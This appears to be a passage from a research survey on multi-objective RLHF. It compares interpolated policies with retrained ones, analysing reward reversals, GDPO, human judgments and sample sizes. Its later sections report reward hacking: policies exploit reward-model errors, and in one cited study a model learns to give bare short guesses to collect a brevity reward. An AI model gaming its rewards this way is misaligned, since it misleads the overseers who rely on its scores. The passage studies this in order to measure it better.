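Subtracting the first inequality from the second gives (v − w)(b − a) ≥ 0, so b is at least as large as a. Each left-hand side is a weighted average of a and b and therefore lies between them. One average is at most zero and the other is at least zero, so a ≤ 0 ≤ b, which means reward 2 cannot fall when its weight rises.

With three or more rewards, the optimal policy's score on one reward can fall as that reward's weight rises, unless the other weights keep their relative proportions. Suppose policy A scores (1, 1, 0) and policy B scores (0, 0, 2). At the weighting (0.4, 0.6, 0), A has the higher weighted score, 1 to 0. At (0.5, 0, 0.5), B has the higher weighted score, 1 to 0.5, so reward 1 drops from 1 to 0 although its weight has risen.

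The argument applies to any fixed set of policies, including interpolated ones. With two rewards, if a developer gives each user the interpolated policy with the highest weighted reward on validation prompts, neither reward's validation score can fall as its weight rises, but this is not guaranteed if the developer sets λ = μ.

### What the KL penalty changes

If training also subtracts the KL penalty, and c is the change in KL, the two conditions become

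(1 − w)a + wb ≤ βc and (1 − v)a + vb ≥ βc.

Subtracting them still gives b ≥ a, because βc cancels. But the two averages no longer have to lie on opposite sides of zero. Only the difference between the rewards is sure to move in the right direction, and the rewards may both rise or both fall.

For example, suppose a prompt has two answers that start out equally likely, and β = 1. Reward 2 is 1 for the better answer and 0 for the other, and reward 1 is a tenth of reward 2. The exact optimum gives the better answer probability σ(0.1μ₁ + μ₂), where σ is the logistic function.

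| μ | Probability of better answer | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 2 minus reward 1 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.525 | 0.052 | 0.525 | 0.472 | 0.001 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.634 | 0.063 | 0.634 | 0.571 | 0.036 |
| (0, 1) | 0.731 | 0.073 | 0.731 | 0.658 | 0.111 |

Reward 1 is highest when it has no weight. On a grid of eleven weightings, with perfect retraining, reward 1 would fall at all ten increases in its weight, while reward 2 would never fall as its own weight rose. Interpolated policies that matched these optima exactly would show the same ten falls in reward 1.

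If the penalty makes reward 2 fall as its weight rises, reward 1 must fall at least as far, because b ≥ a. The second condition then makes c negative, so the KL falls too. If reward 1 or the KL rises instead, the reversal must have another cause, such as noise or a run that stopped before its optimum.

Differentiating the exact optimum shows when to expect this. As weight moves from reward 1 to reward 2, reward 1 changes at the rate

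[Cov(r₁, r₂) − Var(r₁)] / β,

where the covariance and variance are those of the current policy's responses to a given prompt. Reward 1 therefore rises as it loses weight if its correlation with reward 2 exceeds the ratio of its standard deviation to reward 2's. This can happen only to the reward with the smaller spread. If the rewards conflict, so that their correlation is negative, it cannot happen at all.

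Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on the starting model's responses makes these reversals less likely but doesn't rule them out. The rewards may still vary by different amounts across responses to a single prompt, and training can change those amounts.

### Retraining with GRPO and GDPO

Neither guarantee strictly covers policies trained with GDPO, which standardises each reward within a group of responses before adding them up. Suppose one of four responses has only quality 1, two have only quality 2 and one has neither. With equal weights, the first three have the same weighted reward. But GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.32 and the next two 0.18 each, before it rescales the whole batch, because quality 1 is rarer in the group. GRPO adds the rewards first, so it gives all three the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that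 equal weighted rewards need not produce equal advantages when each reward is standardised separately.

GDPO can also prevent reversals. In the two-answer example, standardising makes the two rewards identical, so changing the weighting doesn't affect training and reward 1 no longer falls as its weight rises.

Retrained policies can also respond weakly to the weighting in practice. In the paper that introduced GDPO, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.5 did not consistently increase the share of overlong answers on either of two problem sets, with GRPO or with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at 0.25, and even then not with GRPO on the easier set.

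Some of these changes are tiny. On AIME, a set of 30 competition problems with 16 answers to each, the two GRPO policies at 0.75 and 0.5 differed by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points, or about two answers and one answer out of 480. But Liu and colleagues attribute the weak response mainly to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to be brief much faster than it can learn to be right. When they rewarded brevity only for correct answers, the share of overlong answers rose steadily as the weight on length fell, which had not happened when they changed the weights alone.

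### A mixture that beats its own endpoint

Some reversals benefit users. In 2023 Rame and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator with 2.2 billion parameters on two models of aesthetic quality: ava, trained on 250,000 rated images, and cafe, trained on 3,500 real-life and manga images. Mixing 10% or 20% of the cafe endpoint into the ava endpoint raised the cafe score, as expected, but it also raised the ava score. The ava score therefore fell when the ava endpoint's share rose from 90% to 100%.

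A reward cannot fall as its weight rises in Rame and colleagues' quadratic model, which assumes that each endpoint policy has maximized its own reward. The ava endpoint evidently had not. This is plausible because they generated 10,000 images only once, with the starting model, and fine-tuned a tenth of the model's weights on the higher-scoring half. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have generated new images as the model improved.

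The cafe endpoint scored poorly on ava, but moving the ava policy's weights slightly toward it may have added some of the improvement that the ava run missed. Averaging may also have cancelled some training noise. If so, averaging two ava policies trained with different seeds should help as much as mixing in cafe.

Rame and colleagues scored every model on the same 1,000 held-out prompts, which reduces the noise in the comparison, but they give no interval for the improvement. The 10% and 20% mixtures agree, but this adds only a little support because the two models are nearly the same. If the improvement is real, a user who cares only about ava should receive a mixture, and the chosen gap at that corner weighting is negative instead of zero.

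Their captioning experiment shows the more usual pattern. Apart from some variation that they attribute to noise, BLEU1 and ROUGE each rose as the policy trained on that metric got more weight in the interpolation. The control policies, retrained with different values of μ, gave similar curves.

### Reversal counts on newer models

Karouzos and Aletras report reversal counts for both methods on ten model-task pairs. Each cell in the table lists the count for the first reward named in the task, then the count for the other.

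| Task | Model | Interpolated, 10 steps per reward | Retrained with GDPO, 4 steps per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 3 and 5 | 0 and 1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 2 and 4 | 1 and 0 |
| Accuracy and following instructions | Olmo 3 7B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 1 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 2 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
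| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| Preserved wording and privacy | Qwen3.5-9B | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0 and 3 | 1 and 0 |
| **Total** | | **29 in 200 steps** | **9 in 80 steps** |

Interpolation has more than three times as many reversals as retraining with GDPO, but it also has more steps in which they can occur. The rates per step are 14.5% for interpolation and 11.3% for GDPO. Policies retrained with GRPO had eight reversals in 80 steps, or 10%. Without the two pairs that have mismatched endpoint policies, the rates are similar, with 26 reversals in 160 steps for interpolation and seven in 64 for GDPO.

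Dividing by the number of steps still doesn't make the comparison fair, because a step of 0.1 in the weighting should change a reward less than a step of 0.25. Suppose a reward rises evenly across the range, by a total of five standard deviations of the noise in the difference between two settings. Each of the ten small steps then has a 31% chance of showing a fall, and each of the four large steps an 11% chance. The expected counts are 3.1 and 0.4, although both sets respond equally well. These counts are close to the 3 and 0 helpfulness reversals on Qwen3-4B.

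If a reward's score doesn't depend on its weight, noise should produce about five reversals in ten steps. Interpolation has five for harmlessness on Qwen3-4B, where the highest and lowest mean scores differ by only 0.16 points. Several other methods in the study also have about five per reward, and their scores hardly change with the weighting.

Most of interpolation's reversals come from pairs with narrow ranges like this. Of its 29 reversals, 18 come from the three Qwen models on the helpfulness and harmlessness task, where their endpoint policies barely differed. For each of these models, the reward with the narrower range has more reversals. On the remaining seven pairs, the two methods have almost equal rates, with 11 reversals in 140 steps for interpolation and five in 56 for retraining.

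The criterion for a reversal is also very loose. Karouzos and Aletras count any fall greater than one millionth, using one greedy response per prompt. One more wrong answer among the 300 maths problems lowers accuracy by 0.0033, so it counts as a reversal, as does one more failure among the 111 rewritten comments. Greedy decoding makes the result repeatable on the same prompts, but the sign might change with another sample of prompts.

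Small changes in the merging method can also greatly change the number of reversals. On helpfulness and harmlessness with Qwen3.6-27B, plain interpolation had six reversals and DARE, which merges the same endpoint policies, had one. Their hypervolumes were nearly equal, at 0.7479 and 0.7478, so the difference in reversals probably has little to do with how useful the two sets of policies are.

A low number of reversals also doesn't rule out a reward gap. Interpolation had only two reversals in 20 steps on maths with Qwen3.6-27B, the task and model pair with the strongest evidence that averaging lost performance. A reward can rise with its weight across a whole set of policies while each policy still scores below the one retrained for the same weighting.

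A reward can also fall on individual prompts when its mean does not. With LambdaMix on Qwen3.5-9B, mean harmlessness never fell as its weight rose. But on one question about manipulative marketing, the harmlessness score was 7.8 with none of the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with half and 10.6 with all of it.

### A test for real reversals

Looking for the largest fall on one set of prompts and testing it on another avoids most of these problems.

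1. Score both methods at the same five settings, with μ₁ and λ₁ equal to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
2. On the validation prompts, compare every pair of settings, including those that are not neighbours. For each reward, choose the pair with the largest fall from a lower to a higher weight.
3. Score only the chosen pairs on fresh test prompts. If decoding involves chance, average several responses to each prompt.
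4. Compute a paired bootstrap interval for the change in score. Accept the fall as real for these policies if the entire 95% interval is below zero, and report its size in standard deviations of the reward.
5. Repeat the training runs with other seeds and test the same pair of weightings again. A fall that disappears belongs to one set of training runs, not to the method.

Comparing all pairs can catch a slow decline spread over several steps, each too small to detect by itself. It also gives many chances to find a false reversal, but the fresh prompts protect against that. With two rewards, each method has two tests. Only a fall counts, so the chance of at least one false alarm is at most about 5% when neither reward truly falls.

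The number of prompts limits how small a fall the test can detect. If the difference between two policies' scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across prompts, 1,354 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about 0.08 points. The interpolated harmlessness scores on Qwen3-4B changed by about 0.016 points per step if their range is spread evenly over the ten steps. Few users would notice a fall that small, and detecting it would take about 30,000 prompts.

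Once a fall passes the test, the retrained policies at the same two weightings help to identify its cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards and the KL also fall in the retrained set | The KL penalty | Rescale the rewards or lower β in every run |
| A mixture beats an endpoint policy on that endpoint's own reward | Incomplete endpoint training, or less noise after averaging | Train the endpoint longer, and average two seeds |
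| Both rewards drop in the middle of the interpolated set but not in the retrained set | A barrier between the endpoint policies | Start both endpoint runs from a later shared checkpoint |

*LEMUR* shows a collapse midway between two running policies, but it includes no policies retrained for the same weightings to serve as a control.

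## Reward-model scores and human judgments

Most comparisons so far score policies with the same reward models that trained them, which is circular. A policy can earn a high score by writing good answers or by finding answers the reward model overrates, and the score alone doesn't show which. Human raters could provide an independent check, but very few studies have used them.

### How exploitation distorts the reward gap

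Suppose a reward model's score is the quality that people would see in a response, plus an error ε. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over its training comparisons and still mislead, because optimisation moves the policy toward responses where ε is large and positive. The retrained and interpolated policies may benefit from such errors by different amounts:

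measured gap = true gap + (overrating of the retrained policy − overrating of the interpolated policy).

If the reward models overrate the retrained policy by 0.20 and the interpolated policy by 0.10, a measured lead of 0.05 for the retrained policy is really a deficit of 0.05, so people would prefer the interpolated policy. The bias can also favour interpolation. An endpoint policy trains against a single reward model, with no second reward to penalise it for exploiting that model's errors, and averaging the weights may carry this behaviour into the interpolated policies.

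Reward-model scores become a worse guide to human judgments as training continues. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recounts a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect reward model eventually lowered the score from a stronger one. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a similar design, training a 410-million-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter reward model, with a seven-billion-parameter "gold" reward model standing in for human raters. In the first round of training, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the divergence may stay well below 200 in runs with a stronger penalty.

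### Whether averaging weights reduces exploitation

Averaging policy weights might help because the errors of different reward models partly cancel, but the formula for the exact optimum suggests that retraining gets the same benefit. For small policy changes, training on a score r raises the average of any other quantity f by about Cov(r, f)/β. Suppose each reward model's error has variance s² and is independent of everything else. An endpoint policy's own reward model overrates it by s²/β. At μ = (½, ½), the weighted score overrates the retrained policy by half as much, s²/(2β). If interpolation reproduced the exact optimum, the weighted score would overrate the interpolated policy by the same amount.

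Interpolation can seem to remove reward-model exploitation when interpolated policies are compared with the endpoint policies, yet have no advantage over retraining. If both reward models make the same error, such as overrating long answers, the error does not cancel under either method.

Averaging weights may also leave the policy closer to its starting point, where reward models are more reliable. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cautions that reducing optimisation pressure does not repair an unreliable reward.

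No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether reward models overrate interpolated policies less than retrained ones. The nearest evidence is indirect:

- **Averaging a policy with its own start.** Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of training, each with a new reward model. In one version, they began each round from a mixture of the previous round's initial and final weights. Gold scores improved steadily on average, but the mixture could not rescue the seeds that had exploited the reward model most.
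- **Averaging reward models.** Using the average weights of all their reward models gave Wolf and colleagues no clear gain over using the latest one. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges parts of a single reward model, argues that averaging may reduce errors if they are diverse enough, possibly at the cost of added bias.
- **Training on several rewards.** In image generation, *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a model trained on one reward often left out the background while drawing the requested objects correctly. Training on several rewards delayed such shortcuts and made them less severe, but did not eliminate them.

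The last result suggests that interpolation is at a disadvantage, because it averages the single-reward policies, which are most exposed to exploitation. *Bone Soups* offered a similar explanation for its weak factuality endpoint. It remains an open question whether averaging removes more of this exploitation than it passes on to the interpolated policy.

### Personalized Soups

The main human evidence is from 2023. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, defined three dimensions with two opposite preferences each:

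| Dimension | Preference A | Preference B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | An elementary school student can understand it | Only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | Concise | Very informative, with full background |
| Style | Friendly and funny | Unfriendly |

A simulated user has one preference from each dimension, which makes eight combinations. The policies started from Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, and were trained with PPO on 10,000 prompts. GPT-4 chose one response from each pair according to one preference at a time, and these choices helped train the reward models.

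P-SOUPS, the merged method, trains one policy for each of the six preferences and averages the weights of the three that match the user's preferences. The comparison method, P-MORL, adds the user's three preferences to the prompt and trains on the average of the three rewards. P-MORL is a single model trained on all eight combinations, so it does not retrain a policy for each one.

To compare two methods, a judge decided which response better met each of the user's three preferences. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, and the sign of the sum determined the overall winner. GPT-4 judged responses to 50 prompts for each combination. The human evaluation used 24 crowd workers and produced 30 outcomes for each combination.

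| Judge | P-MORL wins | P-SOUPS wins | Ties | P-MORL's win rate without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 86 | 67 | 87 | 56.2% | 48% to 64% |
| GPT-4 | 154 | 174 | 72 | 47.0% | 42% to 52% |

The paper does not report the intervals. They are probably too narrow, because they assume that every comparison is independent even though the same prompts and raters recur.

Neither judge's preference is statistically significant. If the human raters had no preference, P-MORL would win an average of 76.5 of the 153 decided comparisons, with a standard deviation of √153/2 = 6.2. It won 86, which is 1.5 standard deviations above that average. Chance alone would give one method or the other a lead at least this large about one time in seven. GPT-4's preference for P-SOUPS is weaker, at 1.1 standard deviations. The difference between the judges is 9.3 points with a standard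 error of 4.9, which suggests a real difference but is not conclusive.

Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on the better method in six of the eight combinations. They disagreed on the two that asked for expert and concise answers, where human raters favoured P-MORL by 24 to 14 and GPT-4 favoured P-SOUPS by 45 to 29. On the other six combinations together, both judges were nearly even, with human raters favouring P-MORL by 62 to 53 and GPT-4 favouring P-SOUPS by 129 to 125. The disagreement may reflect how each judge interprets a request for a concise expert answer more than any effect of merging, though such a pattern is easy to find after seeing the results.

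Jang and colleagues also compared P-SOUPS and P-MORL with four other methods, including ordinary RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and prompting without training. With GPT-4 as the judge, P-SOUPS had the highest average win rate across all opponents, at 55.2%, compared with 52.5% for P-MORL. With human raters, P-MORL had the higher average, 58.7% to 55.3%.

The human averages are also uncertain because the paper's detailed counts do not always match its summary of win rates. Recalculating from the counts gives 57.2% for P-MORL and 54.2% for P-SOUPS. For a policy fine-tuned on responses that GPT-4 selected, the counts give 57.5%, but the summary lists 52.2%. With the recalculated averages, P-MORL still ranks above P-SOUPS but is no longer first. The counts and the summary agree on the direct comparison between P-MORL and P-SOUPS.

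The GPT-4 evaluation is also partly circular, since GPT-4 both supplied preferences for the reward models and judged the results. Jang and colleagues also chose training checkpoints by their reward on the 50 evaluation prompts. In a larger test, they added sassy and sarcastic styles, which made 16 combinations. P-SOUPS needed only two new policies for this test and won 59.1% of comparisons against a newly trained P-MORL, as judged by GPT-4 and excluding ties. Human raters did not evaluate the larger test.

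### Newer comparisons

As of October 2026, no newer study appears to have used independent human raters to compare merged policies with retrained ones. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) compared rewarded soup with models that take the reward weighting in the prompt. They scored the Pareto fronts with the training reward models and then used a large language model as judge.

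The closest recent evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who also used a language model as the judge. For two simulated doctors reading radiology summaries, they used the weighting estimated from 500 choices both as λ, to merge 29 endpoint policies, and as μ, to retrain a policy on all 29 rewards. The judge's choices determined the weighting, but it supplied none of the training rewards.

Among comparisons that had a winner, the retrained policy won 59.1% for the ward doctor (95% interval 36% to 77%) and 48.8% for the emergency doctor (42% to 56%). These percentages match 13 wins out of 22 and 98 out of 201, although the test set had 451 reports. Presumably, most of the other comparisons were ties or had a winner that changed with the order of the two summaries. Shen and colleagues averaged each of the adapters' two matrices separately, which should put merging at a disadvantage. The results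 show no clear loss from merging, but the ward doctor's interval is wide enough to include a large one.

The human test did not include a retrained policy. One author, who knew the hypothesis but not which model wrote which caption, judged image captions as a picture-book maker would and then as a magazine editor would. Merged policies fitted to these roles beat an equal average of all the endpoint policies by 44 to 8 and 84 to 7. This shows that adjusting λ can make a difference a person notices, but not how much averaging loses compared with retraining.

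### Scores from outside training

Without human raters, the simplest check is a *held-out* reward, one that neither method trained on. In 2023, Rame and colleagues interpolated between the BLEU1 and ROUGE endpoint policies for captioning and also scored the results on other caption metrics. The interpolated policies consistently improved on the endpoints, and the best λ depended on the metric. For example, BLEU2, which counts matching word pairs, was highest near the BLEU1 endpoint.

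The improvement on held-out metrics is some evidence that interpolation's gains extend beyond the training rewards. But all the metrics compare a caption with the same human captions, so exploiting one metric may also raise scores on another. The reported improvement is also relative to the endpoint policies. Measuring the reward gap between interpolated and retrained policies would require held-out scores for the retrained policies too.

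Rame and colleagues describe rewarded soup as a remedy for "reward misspecification", but their proof covers only the case where the user's true reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, with weights unknown until after training. If every reward model overrates confident falsehoods, no weighting of them can correct the error.

Held-out reward models have a further weakness, which is that they are often wrong. The gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) agreed with 75.2% of the preferences in its validation data. If its errors were random, a method that people prefer 55% of the time would win only

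0.55 × 0.752 + 0.45 × 0.248 = 52.5%

of the model's comparisons. Real errors are not random, and a second reward model trained on similar data may repeat those of the first. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) notes that even groups of reward models can have correlated errors.

AI judges can follow written instructions, so an evaluator can change the priorities without training a new reward model. But they may favour long answers, a familiar style or whichever response comes first. Length is a particular concern because it can account for much of the apparent improvement from RLHF, as *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* recounts. If retraining produces longer answers than interpolation, a judge that favours long answers will favour retraining at every weighting.

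Shen and colleagues took two precautions that would also suit a comparison with retraining. They showed each pair to the judge in both orders and counted only consistent choices when calculating win rates. In a separate check, they kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10% of their average. Among these pairs, a story model fitted to a simulated children's librarian won 54 of 55 decided comparisons when the librarian judged, but only 5 of 49 when a literary editor did, so length could not explain the preference. Matching by length discards many pairs, and those that remain may not be typical.

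The code and maths studies used unit tests and exact answers, which don't require a learned judge. These methods check only part of what matters, since a model can reach the right answer by invalid reasoning. Simulated tasks such as the one in *LEMUR* don't require a learned judge either, because the simulator supplies the true rewards.

Checkable rewards can also mislead when training adds them up. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct maths answers and for short ones. When the two rewards were simply added, a small model learned to give a bare guess of eight tokens. An invented example shows why. Suppose a model that reasons at length solves 60% of problems, while a short guess is almost never right. If correctness has weight μ₁ and brevity has weight 1 − μ₁, reasoning scores 0.6μ₁ on average and guessing scores about 1 − μ₁, so guessing scores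 higher whenever μ₁ is below about 0.625. On harder problems, where reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, guessing scores higher whenever μ₁ is below about 0.83.

The guess is the right response for a user who weights the rewards equally. It is a failure only if the user cares more about correctness than the weighting reflects, which is how the paper defines the problem. A four-billion-parameter model solved 22.0% of problems within four attempts when the rewards were simply added, and 58.1% when brevity was rewarded only for correct answers. The paper did not test interpolation. A benchmark on such rewards should report correctness separately, since a retrained policy could have a higher weighted reward than an interpolated one but be much less useful.

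### Putting a reward weighting to a human rater

Human raters are the most direct check, but RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, so raters need time and reference material to judge factuality. They also need instructions that match μ, because ratings made without a stated priority measure something other than the weighted reward. In a separate test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the user's preferences, and ordinary RLHF came first.

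Few people can apply a weighting such as (0.7, 0.3) in their heads. Raters can instead rate each dimension separately, and the experimenter can combine the ratings using the weights μ. The experimenter can then reuse the ratings for every weighting that compares the same two policies.

Raters should record how much better one response is than the other on each dimension. If they only vote for the better response on each of two dimensions, the more heavily weighted dimension decides every comparison unless it is tied, so weights of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) produce the same winners. At equal weights, a narrow win on completeness cancels out a heavy loss on factuality. A seven-point scale avoids both problems, provided raters use it consistently and don't let their impression of one quality affect their ratings of the others.

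Weights on the standardised rewards also need converting to weights on the human ratings. Suppose one standard deviation of the completeness reward corresponds to 0.8 rating points, and one standard deviation of the factuality reward to 0.4. Equal weights on the standardised rewards are then equivalent to weights of ⅓ on the completeness rating and ⅔ on the factuality rating, because a rating point of factuality represents twice as many standard deviations as a rating point of completeness. An experimenter can estimate these conversion rates from the starting model's responses before comparing the methods.

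Raters can instead choose between two outputs under a stated priority, such as "choose the more factual summary unless the other is much more complete". This is closer to how people normally choose, and it can capture preferences that a weighted sum misses. But raters may interpret "much more" differently, and each priority needs new ratings. Repeating some pairs with the priorities reversed would show whether raters follow the instruction. If their choices hardly change, they are judging general quality instead.

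### How many comparisons to collect

Suppose people truly prefer one method 55% of the time, 5 points above an even split. For an 80% chance of detecting this with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of decided comparisons is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 783.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and set the false-alarm rate and the chance of detection, respectively. With the 153 decided human comparisons in *Personalized Soups*, the same calculation gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if people prefer one side in about 61% or more of decided comparisons.

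Other designs need different numbers.

| Design | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Direct choice, no ties | 783 |
| Direct choice, 36% ties as in *Personalized Soups* | about 1,230 |
| Direct choice by a judge who is right 75.2% of the time, with random errors | about 3,090 |
| Each method against the same third model, with win rates of 55% and 50% | about 1,560 for each method |
| Graded ratings with normally distributed differences | about 500 |

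The third row applies only if errors are random, because extra comparisons can average those out. If a judge consistently favors long answers, the result will be wrong no matter how many comparisons are made.

Reusing prompts also raises the number of comparisons needed. If each prompt appears in eight comparisons and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, that number must rise by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. Using a new prompt for each comparison avoids this increase.

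These totals are for a single weighting, so a study with a limited budget should start at μ = (½, ½), where the gap is likely to be largest. Raters can split their comparisons among policies trained with different seeds, which requires more training runs but no more ratings.
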